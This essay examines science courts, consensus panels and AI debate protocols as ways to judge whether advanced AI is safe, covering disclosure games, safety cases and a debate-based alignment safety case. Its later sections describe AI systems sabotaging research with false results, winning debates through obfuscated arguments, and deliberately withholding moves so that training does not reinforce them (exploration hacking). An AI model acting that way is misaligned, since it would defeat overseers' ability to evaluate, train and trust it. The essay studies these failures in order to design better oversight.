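# Science courts and adversarial hearings on whether advanced AI is safe

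## What a science court is, and the AI claim it would judge

A science court is a public hearing on a disputed question of technical fact. Advocates for the opposing answers argue before judges who have scientific training but no part in the dispute. The judges then publish a ruling on the facts but do not recommend a policy. The American physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed such a hearing in 1967, and a task force under President Gerald Ford worked out a procedure for it in 1976. The full-scale trial supporters planned never took place.

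The usual alternative to a science court is a consensus panel, a committee of experts that studies a question together and issues one agreed report. It is an open question whether a science court, or a similar process, would do better than a panel for any contested technology. For advanced AI the question is practical, because experts disagree about whether a given system is safe, and somebody has to decide which systems may run.

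### The problem Kantrowitz saw

Many public decisions have a scientific part and a moral or political part. Kantrowitz called these "mixed decisions", according to Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*. Whether to build a nuclear power plant is a standard example. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, divide it into two questions: how many cancers a year the radiation will cause, and how many cancers a year people should accept in return for the electricity. Radiation biologists know more than the rest of us about the first question but have no special standing on the second.

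In practice, governments tended to get both answers together. Officials who wanted scientific advice appointed advisory committees, which Kantrowitz distrusted because their members had often made up their minds beforehand and often did not have to answer to the public for their conclusions. Public debate was no better. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who independently reached much the same proposal, recalled that hundreds of scientists signed a petition against nuclear power in the *New York Times* one day, and hundreds signed one in favour on another. Readers could learn nothing about reactors by counting the signatures. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, wrote that technical expertise had come to seem to him no more reliable than psychiatric testimony in a courtroom.

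Governments often could not wait for experts to agree. The legal scholar Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, pointed out that scientists can wait forever for a correct answer, but legislators have to act within a limited time, and that making a decision sometimes matters more than making the correct one. If a food additive may cause cancer, delay may lead to more cases and raise the cost to firms that have come to depend on the additive. A government in that position needs an interim statement of the facts that says how uncertain they are.

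Kantrowitz offered three rules for producing one. The first is to separate the scientific part of the decision from the political and moral part and deal with it on its own. The second is to separate the judge from the advocate, since someone arguing for one answer lacks the detachment that judgment needs. The third is to publish the result, so that others can use it and the judges are accountable for it. A committee whose members present the arguments and then decide between them breaks the second rule, however honest they are.

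The 1967 article in *Science* drew little attention. Others had similar ideas, including the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who in 1972 suggested adversarial debate for questions that scientists can pose but cannot answer by science alone. In 1975 Kantrowitz restated his rules in *American Scientist* with two additions. Advocates could now cross-examine each other to expose weak points, and the judges would form a standing body of distinguished people devoted to this work. Jurs observes that these changes turned a temporary advisory committee into something much more like a permanent court.

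The science court also had a political motive. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, argued that whoever holds both the power to state the facts and the power to decide will be tempted to state facts that suit the decision. Kantrowitz proposed that scientists who speak to the public or to officials on a matter of policy should be ready to answer questions in public from expert adversaries. Critics from 1976 onwards denied that facts and values can be separated so easily, an objection that later attempts to hold a science court partly tested. Kantrowitz claimed only that "you can better separate facts and values if you try." The essay's examples of facts distorted by values are mostly warnings of harm, from Malthus on famine to climate scientists on global warming, so a reader who worries about new technology may wonder how neutral Kantrowitz was. The court's rules can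 be sound whatever their inventor's sympathies, but the choice of judges should not depend on anyone's sympathies.

### The 1976 procedure, step by step

The task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, published its plan, *Science Court Experiment* (August 1976), in *Science*. "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth," its members wrote, in a passage quoted by the law professor Field in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (2000). They hoped it would provide a credible technical basis for decisions that could not wait.

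The organisers would first choose an important public decision on which technical experts disagreed about the relevant facts. The task force looked to the National Science Foundation, the US government agency that funds basic research, to cover the costs of the first case. The court would then invite interested groups to submit proposals for arguing a side, and would choose among them much as a government agency chooses a contractor. The advocates, whom the plan called case managers, would therefore be partisans who already knew the evidence and cared about the outcome, unlike a lawyer taking on a case or a committee member playing devil's advocate.

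Under the plan, the judges would be established scientists from fields adjacent to the dispute. Researchers in the disputed area and anyone else with a bias were excluded. A physicist, for example, can follow an argument about the design of a cancer study, and their career doesn't depend on the answer. One critic, Richard Talbott, saw a contradiction in this, since anyone competent to understand the technical issues has probably already formed firm views about them. The task force's answer was to choose judges from adjacent fields, which works best when those fields are close enough for their members to follow the evidence but distant enough that they don't mind who wins. This is harder in a young field where scientists in all the neighbouring fields have taken sides. A referee would keep order, and the task force suggested a scientist for this role, with a lawyer as adviser, so that the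 scientific community would remain responsible for the proceedings.

Next, each case manager submits a written list of factual statements with supporting documents, and the court removes any statement that expresses a policy preference. Each side then accepts or challenges every statement on the other's list. Unchallenged statements go straight onto a list of agreed facts. Mazur, who drafted most of the plan with Kantrowitz, thought this procedure was the most important thing the task force added to the earlier proposals, because it gives the policy maker something useful before anyone has argued in front of a judge.

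In the mid-1970s, citizens' groups in upstate New York opposed a new kind of very high-voltage transmission line. Two researchers at a hospital in Syracuse, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, argued that the electromagnetic fields around the lines might endanger people. Mazur, who was refereeing the dispute by letter, asked them to state the facts they meant to establish. Their first claim was that such fields can cause biological effects in human beings. Experts on the other side objected that nobody could refute this. "Biological effects" covers almost anything, and to disprove "can," a critic would have to show that the fields cannot have such an effect under any circumstances.

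So Becker and Marino rewrote it. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design would be more likely than an unexposed population to differ in growth, signs of stress, nerve and heart function, and behaviour. They named measurements for each, such as height and weight for growth. A comparison of exposed and unexposed people could now count against the claim. Two of the opposing experts found it specific enough to say that they thought it false. Another still wanted the strength of the field and a closed list of measurements, because otherwise the critics could always propose more measurements if the named ones showed nothing. That objection seems right, and another round of letters could have dealt with it.

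Mazur stopped there, so the remaining steps are hypothetical. Suppose the revised statement is that children who live beside the line for five years grow more slowly than similar children who live elsewhere. If the utility's case manager accepts it, it joins the agreed list without a hearing. If she challenges it, the critics present their study in public and she cross-examines them. She might ask how they chose the comparison children, or whether the families beside the line were poorer to begin with. The critics may also cross-examine her experts. The judges then uphold the statement, reject it, or find that the evidence doesn't support a ruling either way, in which case they can suggest research that would. The hearing does not consider the statement "the line should not be built".

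It is unclear how literally the task force meant "cross-examine". Martin thought the questioning could be oral or written, under informal rules, with a referee to prevent badgering. He valued it because it makes opponents address the same point. Otherwise, two learned papers can reach opposite conclusions without either answering the other's argument. Field is less enthusiastic, noting that most scientists would dread the experience and that a witness's demeanour has little to do with which of two scientific statements is correct. This is a good objection to theatrical courtroom questioning, but it doesn't apply to requiring each side to answer the other's best question in writing.

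The court's final report sorts the statements into those both sides accept, those the judges have ruled on, and those nobody can yet settle. *Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) explains that a ruling holds only until new evidence arrives.

The wording of the claim therefore matters a great deal, and a vague claim can look precise. Mazur and colleagues cite a scientist who opposed supersonic airliners and wanted a science court to consider whether there had been "probable cause" to believe that exhaust from a fleet of them would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would satisfy that wording, so the scientist ran almost no risk of losing.

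### From a nickname to *Engines of Creation*

Kantrowitz wanted to call his invention the Institution for Scientific Judgment. The journalist Daniel Greenberg renamed it the "science court" in February 1976, in an article that Mazur remembered as snide. Two weeks later the *New York Times* used the new name and illustrated it with laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Critics were soon writing of a supreme court of science, although the court's rulings were not meant to be binding. Kantrowitz later said that accepting the name had been a mistake. Mazur thought it reminded people of Galileo's time, when an established authority could dictate the accepted view of the sun's motion.

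In September 1976 about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, officials and reporters met at Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its best-known critic but ended up endorsing a test. Kantrowitz reported that the meeting had generally endorsed the proposal, whereas the correspondent for *Nature* heard a lot of speculation and thought nothing had really been decided. By January 1977 twenty-eight leaders of scientific societies had supported an experiment. Later that month Jimmy Carter succeeded Ford as president, the new administration had other priorities, and the plans for a test faded.

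The idea survived among people who thought about technologies that did not exist yet. The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave it a chapter in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular nanotechnology that also dealt with artificial intelligence. He used the milder term "fact forum". Each side would list its key factual claims in order of importance, a referee would look for wording that both could accept, and a technical panel would write opinions on whatever remained in dispute. This would have appealed to Drexler's readers because a technology nobody has built has no accident record to consult, so disputes about it depend on arguments.

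*Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (Garfield, 1989) used the somewhat similar case of missile defence, then a live issue, to show which questions a science court would decide. The court might judge whether a shield in space could work and how its cost compared with that of the alternatives, but not whether the country should deploy one.

### Panels, safety cases and general autonomous AI

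The AI systems in question are general and autonomous: they can pursue goals across most fields of work with little human direction. A program that reads mammograms does not qualify, however accurate it is, and neither does a chatbot that only answers questions. General systems are harder to judge for safety because a system that can take on almost any work will meet situations its makers did not anticipate, whereas one can list most of the ways a mammogram reader might fail.

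To show that such a system was safe, a developer would write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. The developer would break the overall claim into narrower ones until each rested on something that another person could check, such as a test result or a feature of the design. In a science court, the safety case would be one side's brief, and the other side could answer with a risk case, arguing that the same system is not acceptably safe.

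A consensus panel could read the same safety case. Its members would question the developer, deliberate among themselves and try to agree on a statement they could all sign. In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences convenes many such committees, which can do some of their work in private. Field recounts that in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that a statute requiring advisory meetings to be public applied to the academy's committees when they advise federal agencies. A bill to exempt them passed through Congress in four days.

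Panels have the advantage that they need no cross-examination and no member has to argue for a side. Garfield also raised a dilemma for defenders of the science court. If its rulings carried great authority, they might shut down public debate about everything else that matters in the decision, but if they carried little, it is unclear what would distinguish the court from any other advisory panel. I think most defenders would have to say their best reply is that opposing advocates at a hearing may bring out evidence and weaknesses that panel members would miss in discussion. Whether they do is partly a theoretical question and partly an experimental one.

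### Why "this system is safe" is several claims

Neither a court nor a panel could do much with the bare claim that an AI system is safe, because nobody can demonstrate the absence of an unlimited range of possible harms. The first claim about transmission lines has the same fault in reverse. Mazur and colleagues illustrate the problem with an allegation that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. To reject it outright, judges would need evidence that the juice has no effect on any conceivable form of illness or death. Its defenders could truthfully say only that they had looked for certain harms and not found them. The judges would have to let the allegation stand, and the public might take their report as a warning about apple juice.

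The remedy is to limit the claim's range, as Becker and Marino did. For an AI system, that means specifying the system, the setting, the time period, and the tolerated level of risk.

The claim has to name a particular version of the system, together with its tools, because the same model with access to a bank account or a laboratory is in effect a different machine. If the developer retrains it, the evidence may no longer apply. The claim also has to describe the setting, which covers who may use the system, what it can access and who monitors it. It has to state a period because users find new uses and attackers find new methods, so a claim that holds for three months may fail over ten years. It also has to state a level of risk, because every useful machine carries some.

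A usable claim might be that one copy of version A, working for a year as a programmer inside a company's network and unable to alter itself, has less than one chance in 100,000 of causing an incident that kills someone. The figure is arbitrary, but it shows how hard such a claim would be to prove from experience alone. If the true yearly chance of a fatal incident is *p*, and copies fail independently, the probability of seeing none in *n* copy-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a chance as high as *p* with 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. For one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 copy-years without a death. Running 300,000 copies for a year would not really provide this evidence, because identical copies share their faults and may all fail on the same day. The developer will have to argue from design and tests,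 and opponents can then challenge each step of the argument.

The figure also needs a denominator. At one in 100,000 per copy per year, a million copies would cause about ten fatal incidents a year. Whether ten is acceptable is a policy question, like how many cancers to accept in exchange for electricity. So the legislature or the regulator would have to set the tolerated level before the hearing, and the judges would rule on whether the system meets it. Martin warns that policy can also enter the factual findings in a less obvious way. An expert who builds a mathematical model often has to assign values to quantities that nobody knows, and each such choice is a decision about how to proceed in ignorance. He wanted each choice labelled, along with its effect on the answer.

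### Who would need a ruling under a ban

Suppose a legislature, or a group of governments by treaty, had banned general autonomous AI until someone showed it to be safe. The developer would then bear the burden of proof, meaning it would lose if the evidence settled nothing. Field writes that "facts are not negotiable, but presumptions are." For AI, the presumption might matter more than the facts, because a science court finds some statements unanswerable on present evidence. The same judges could reach that finding on the same evidence with or without a ban, but the system would keep running if there were no ban and stay switched off if there were one.

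Two mistakes are possible: declaring an unsafe system safe (wrongful clearance) and keeping the ban on a safe one (wrongful retention). A strict burden of proof makes wrongful clearance rarer but wrongful retention more common. The ban can also make that burden harder to meet by limiting tests of the system. Kantrowitz pointed out that hopes lead people to act, which tests the hope, while fears lead to restrictions, which often prevent the test. A ban that forbade even contained research would deprive the developer of most of the evidence that could lift it. Allowing such research would let evidence accumulate, though the research might carry its own risk.

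The developer would be the obvious party to ask for a hearing, but it wants to know about version A, while the legislature has banned a class of systems and wants to know whether the ban can be lifted for all or some definable part of that class. Field similarly distinguishes between deciding whether one nuclear plant may operate and deciding whether to license plants of that type, and thinks a science court is more useful for the general question. A favourable ruling on version A might therefore justify exempting only version A.

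Other governments in a treaty would also need a ruling, since each would have reason to distrust a rival's assurance that its own system was harmless. Some supporters of a ban would lift it only on "broad scientific consensus", which sounds more like the product of a panel than of an adversarial hearing. Mazur and colleagues doubted that a science court's report would move the advocates or the groups behind them. They expected it to matter to members of the public who had not taken a side but whose interests were at stake, and under a ban on general autonomous AI that would be nearly everyone.

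## Theory: when opposing advocates should reveal more than a panel

Economists have compared advocates with neutral investigators since at least the 1980s, usually with law courts in mind. They model a hearing as a game, in which each party acts in its own interest given what it expects the others to do, and ask how much the judge will know at the end. Although such a model can't predict how real scientists behave, it can show which assumptions the case for advocates depends on. One can then ask whether a hearing on an AI system would meet them.

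### What a judge can learn from silence

Suppose a developer has tested its system and has a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It can show the judges the grade or withhold it, but it can't forge one. A developer with a 5 will show it. The judges then know that a silent developer has a 4 or less, so a developer with a 4 will show its grade too, to avoid being grouped with worse systems. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2. Only a developer with a 1 gains nothing by showing its grade, so the judges can infer a 1 from silence. Economists call this unravelling, and it works without an opposing advocate.

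Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common assumption that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a decision-maker may not need competition if she reasons strategically and knows the issues and the parties' aims. If she lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough to make up for them, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will then want to show whatever the other would rather hide.

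The judges in a science court come from adjacent fields and may not know which tests a developer could have run, so they need an opposing advocate. But the advocate can reveal evidence the developer hides, such as a failed test, only if she has it too. An AI developer usually holds nearly everything she would need, including the model, the training records and the results of internal tests.

Unravelling also fails when the judges don't know whether the developer has anything to hide, a case that *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, one test would settle the matter, and the judges think there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer has run it. A developer with a bad result will keep quiet. Since a silent developer may simply not have run the test, the judges should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 71 per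 cent. If they knew the test had been run, they could be certain that a silent developer's system was unsafe. One remedy is to make developers register their tests before running them.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an adversarial hearing with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates for himself. The adversarial procedure was strictly better, even though Shin assumed that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, because when neither side produces conclusive evidence, the arbitrator can still learn something by asking which side should have been able to produce it.

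A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. A system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer learns the truth with probability 0.9 and the critic with probability 0.3, and each speaks only if the truth helps their side. If both are silent, either the system is safe and the developer failed to find out (probability 0.05), or it is unsafe and the critic failed to find out (0.35). The judges should therefore rule against the developer, which is wrong only when the system is safe, so their overall error rate is 5 per cent. An investigating judge who learns the truth with probability 0.6, the average of the two, has to guess in the other 40 per cent of cases and is wrong in half of them, an error rate of 20 per cent. In this example the advantage disappears if the two parties are equally well informed. That fits the explanation in an earlier draft of Shin (1996), that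 improvements in one party's information bring increasing returns while improvements in the arbitrator's do not.

This is a decent argument for placing the burden on the developer, as a ban would, but a poor one for having a critic. The error rate would stay at 5 per cent even if the critic had no chance of learning the truth, because the judges already treat the developer's silence as an admission.

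An opposing advocate becomes useful when evidence comes in several pieces. A developer might show a good result on a standard test and keep back a failed internal trial that the judges don't know about. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this situation. In the model, there is always one suggestive piece of evidence and sometimes a second, decisive one, and the judge can't tell whether a party who shows only the first is hiding the second. An opponent with no evidence of her own can still cross-examine to persuade the judge that something is missing.

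In Fluet and Lanzi's model, cross-examination by itself makes rulings less accurate. The examiner wants to win, so she chooses the questions that the witness is most likely to fail, provided that a failure is still just enough to persuade the judge. The judge is then at even odds, so half of the rulings she overturns were right, and her questions move errors from one side to the other without reducing them. In their numerical example, 85 per cent of the parties who are hiding something fail her questions, as do 44 per cent of those who are not. Both sides also search less hard for evidence when they expect such questioning. The chance that the party with the burden of proof finds it falls from 86 to 79 per cent, and the opponent's chance falls from 50 to 31 per cent.

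Re-examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions after cross-examination, corrects much of this. For a given body of evidence, cross-examination followed by re-examination produces fewer errors than no examination, although the party with the burden of proof still has less reason to search for evidence than it would with no examination. Questions from the judges can have the same effect as re-examination. A science court that allows cross-examination should therefore let the developer's experts answer again at the end, or have the judges ask the question that the cross-examiner deliberately left out.

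Each side's money matters as well as its access. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, model an adversarial judge who compares each side's most favourable piece of evidence, and an ideal inquisitor who averages a neutral sample. Neither does better in every case. Comparing extremes seems reasonable if both sides search equally hard, but a company that can pay for two hundred studies will have a more flattering best study than a critic who can pay for ten. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the parties' private wealth limits what they can investigate under the adversarial one. Public funding for the critic would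 partly answer this objection.

Everything so far assumes that nobody falsifies evidence. Vaccari (2023) points out that a decision-maker can rely on well-informed opposing parties when the burden of misreporting is enough to deter it, and that in many situations it isn't. If test logs never leave the developer's computers, a court would want somebody else to repeat at least some of the tests.

### Why two searchers can cost less than one

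Disclosure models mostly concern evidence that somebody already holds. Often nobody has looked for the evidence yet, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an investigator has searched properly. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) bases its case for opposing advocates on this difficulty. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates their model in a form simple enough to work through by hand.

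Suppose a regulator can relax the conditions on an AI system, tighten them, or leave them alone. There may be evidence for relaxing them and, independently, evidence for tightening them. If the regulator receives only one kind, it makes the change that evidence supports. If it receives neither or both, it leaves the conditions alone. It can't verify how hard anyone searched or write a contract that depends on the quality of the evidence, so it has to base pay on the decision.

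Suppose each search succeeds with probability 0.3 and takes effort worth 1 unit of money. The regulator hires two advocates and promises each a fee if the decision goes her way. An advocate wins only if she searches and finds something while her opponent finds nothing. If both search, this has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for each advocate, so a fee of 1/0.21, or about 4.8, just covers her effort. On average the regulator pays each advocate 1, for a total of 2, which equals the value of their combined effort.

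Now suppose the regulator hires one investigator to do both searches. If it rewarded her for a decision to leave things alone, she could earn the reward by doing nothing, so it pays her only for a move in either direction. A second search wins her the fee if it succeeds and the first one fails (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), but loses her the fee if both succeed (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), because the two findings cancel. It therefore raises her chance of collecting by only 0.12, and the fee has to be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, for her to do the second search. She collects it with probability 0.42, so the regulator pays 3.5 on average for work that costs 2.

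If a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the advocate's fee is *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] and the single investigator's is *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)]. The single investigator's fee grows without limit as *x* approaches one half. At one half or above, no fee can induce her to make the second search, because it is at least as likely to lose her the reward as to earn it. This comparison favors the single investigator, because it assumes she commits to both searches in advance. If she can stop after a success, she will, because nothing she could find afterward would raise her pay.

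It is debatable how far this argument applies to a consensus panel, whose members don't normally receive a bonus when policy changes. But scientists advance their careers by reporting findings, and one who finds a worrying result and then spends a month finding the innocent explanation for it may end up with little to report. The argument applies to a panel to the extent that its members get credit for changing something.

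A related problem arises when advocates work at the same time and hear of each other's results. Once one side has found its evidence, the most the other can do is return the decision to the status quo. The regulator has to pay for that outcome too, and it ends up paying more than the searches cost. Beniers and colleagues show that having the advocates search in turn avoids this. After the first has reported, the regulator knows which decision the second advocate's evidence would produce and can pay for that decision alone. In the example, the second advocate would get 1/0.3, or about 3.3, for restoring the status quo after the first side's success. Searching in turn takes longer, or allows less searching if time is short. A developer's safety case followed by a critic's risk case already has this order.

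Strong opinions can motivate people as well as fees do. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) finds that an adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker works harder to acquire information but discloses less of it, and that the decision-maker still benefits from some disagreement. The 1976 plan's case managers are partisan advisers of this kind, and their opponents are meant to bring out what they withhold.

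It is less clear whether the opponents make up for all of it. According to Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, advocates search harder than a judge would and the judge can learn from what they leave out, but a "communication problem" between them can make the inquisitorial procedure more accurate. Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, compares experts hired by the parties with neutral experts appointed by the court. For the same amount of advice, the court decides more accurately with neutral experts, because no party has filtered what they say. But at some levels of cost, the parties will hire experts and the court won't. Roughly, advocates produce more evidence than a panel would, but a panel makes better use of the evidence it has.

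### Debate between AI systems

The judge in these models may lack information, but she understands whatever the parties show her. A judge of an advanced AI system may not, because the argument for its safety could be too long or technical for any person to follow. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger advisers. Two AI systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. Training rewards the systems only for winning. Irving and colleagues meant the game as a way to train honest systems, but it also describes a hearing in which both advocates know far more than the judge.

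The debaters follow one line of argument down to something the judge can check, instead of setting out every argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent alleges that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent challenges a single step, a call to a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without reading the program.

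Irving and colleagues studied how much debate could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can decide the problems in the class P on its own. If one adviser gives it a written argument, it can decide NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check, as with a completed sudoku. If two opposed advisers play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, it can decide PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

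Counting prime numbers is one of their examples. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. Bob makes her split the total between the two halves of the range, and she claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false, and Bob points to the second. She then splits that count the same way. After at most seven rounds, she has to claim that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime, and the judge can refute her by dividing it by 7. If the range ran up to a hundred-digit number, no judge could count the primes, but the halving would still take only about 332 rounds.

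*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge also doesn't need to read the whole exchange. For any question debate can decide, the debaters can structure the exchange so that the judge inspects only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the prime game, Bob can always find the false half. If he couldn't, Alice could win with a false total, and rewarding the winner would train the systems to mislead. Irving and colleagues say the claim is empirical and may hold in some settings and not in others. They also say that debate is no use for deciding whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

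Adding debaters doesn't necessarily help either. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) presents a toy model in which debaters choose in turn between two answers. Each wants the human to choose its answer and would very slightly prefer the human to be wrong, while the truth is slightly easier to support. The debaters all give the true answer if their number is even and the false one if it is odd. An odd number can't divide equally, so the truth's small advantage never breaks a tie. The result is too delicate to design a court around, but it is a reason not to assume that a third advocate must be an improvement.

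### Arguments too tangled to refute

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes identified a way for a dishonest debater to win, called an obfuscated argument. The debater takes an easy question and breaks the wrong answer down into sub-claims so hard that nobody can tell which one is false. The opponent knows that the answer is wrong but can't find the mistake. The judge can't simply reject the argument, because a sound argument with difficult steps looks the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. The prime game avoids them only because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

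The same thing could happen in a hearing even if both sides were honest. A safety case might link several hundred claims about how a system acquired its knowledge and contain an error that neither the developer nor the critic could locate.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a repair in which the debater with the correct answer gets the larger expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. In exchange, the protocol gives up the narrowing-down and requires debaters to write out their whole argument in steps that a human could judge. In the programming example, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A human judge could check any part of the result, but the whole argument has to be written out, and debate was attractive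 because it made that unnecessary.

Prover-estimator debate again narrows the dispute, but the critic, Bob, no longer has to find the false sub-claim. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, now the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the argument contains an error that neither can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities throughout and Alice can't reliably show that any particular one is unreasonable, so she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

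The protocol puts some honest provers at a disadvantage, because Bob can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little, if those small doubts together change the conclusion. Alice is sure of winning with a true claim only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the sub-claims shift slightly. If every argument she can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Applied to a ban, the protocol accepts more wrongful retention to avoid wrongful clearance. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

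*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the critic's job simpler still. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a question support it, and she says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from the two-thirds she named, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misdescribed one. Ten independent picks raise that to about 94 per cent. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and she loses if he is right.

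Each debater then does best by being honest on every individual question, whatever the other does, whereas the earlier guarantee against a dishonest prover held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on this class of problems if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

A safety case that fails if any one of its forty sub-claims fails is as sensitive as a forty-part argument can be, and a critic would have to check every part. A developer who wants a manageable hearing should give the system overlapping protections, which are also good engineering, so that several would have to fail together before anyone came to harm.

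### Four claims in a debate-based safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked what a developer would have to show in order to rest a claim of safety on this theory. They wrote the sketch at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It concerns a slightly superhuman AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. One copy answers questions and can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The case rests on four claims:

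1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well is mostly honest, giving wrong answers in no more than a small, stated fraction of cases.
3. Because training continues while the system is in use, its error rate stays below a stated limit.
4. In this setting, a system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about training fails if the system deliberately avoids some successful moves so that training will not reinforce them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues had ideas for detecting this but no robust method. The claim about honesty needs human judges who mostly reward correct answers and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. The experiments that Buhl and colleagues cite on this are mixed, with debate helping mainly when the debaters have information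 the judge lacks.

The claim about the setting requires low stakes. The most harm a single decision could do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before its next round of training, must be small compared with everything at stake. A research assistant in a sealed data centre might meet this condition. A general autonomous system that controls money or machinery might do irreparable harm with one decision, even if its average error rate is low. Buhl and colleagues discuss ways of extending the argument to such systems, but they did not think anyone could yet make a strong version of it even for the research assistant.

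A science court could take these claims one at a time. The claim about the setting looks like a familiar engineering question, which a critic could test by trying to break out of the data centre. The claim about exploration hacking is more like the unrevealed coin, because the evidence lies in the workings of a model that neither side can fully understand.

### The best case for a panel

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes that remains the best formal argument for asking several experts. Suppose the members of a panel err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time on a panel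 of three, about 92 per cent on a panel of eleven, and more than 99.9 per cent on a panel of 101.

Condorcet's theorem describes what a panel could achieve if its members reached their judgements separately. Members of a real consensus panel deliberate instead, which lets them pool what they know but also lets a confident member mislead the rest.

The majority's high accuracy depends on the members' independence and falls quickly without it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all eleven members share one false assumption and err together, and that otherwise they are independent and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is then right in 0.8 × 92 per cent of cases, or about 74 per cent, which is little better than a single member in the original example. Enlarging the panel hardly helps, since even the majority of a thousand members can't be right more than 80 per cent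 of the time.

An opposing advocate has a reason to look for the false assumption. If she had an even chance of exposing it, and the members then went back to judging independently, the panel would be right about 83 per cent of the time. But she may well share the assumption. People who evaluate AI systems tend to assume that a system behaves in use much as it does in tests, and if that is wrong for some system, its critics could be as mistaken as its developer.

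Shared error is therefore a real danger for AI safety claims, but one-sided evidence is the more relevant problem, and it causes much of the shared error. If a developer withholds a failed trial, all eleven panel members read the same incomplete file and are likely to make the same mistake. The advocate against the system reads that file too, but she has more reason than the panel to ask what is missing. Judges who place the burden of proof on the developer can count an unanswered question against it, but she can't supply the missing result herself. Under these models, opposing advocates should reveal more than a panel when the one arguing against the system can inspect it, run her own tests and pay for them. If she can do none of this, a panel with the power to demand the developer's records is the better choice.

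## Experiments with human advocates and decision-makers

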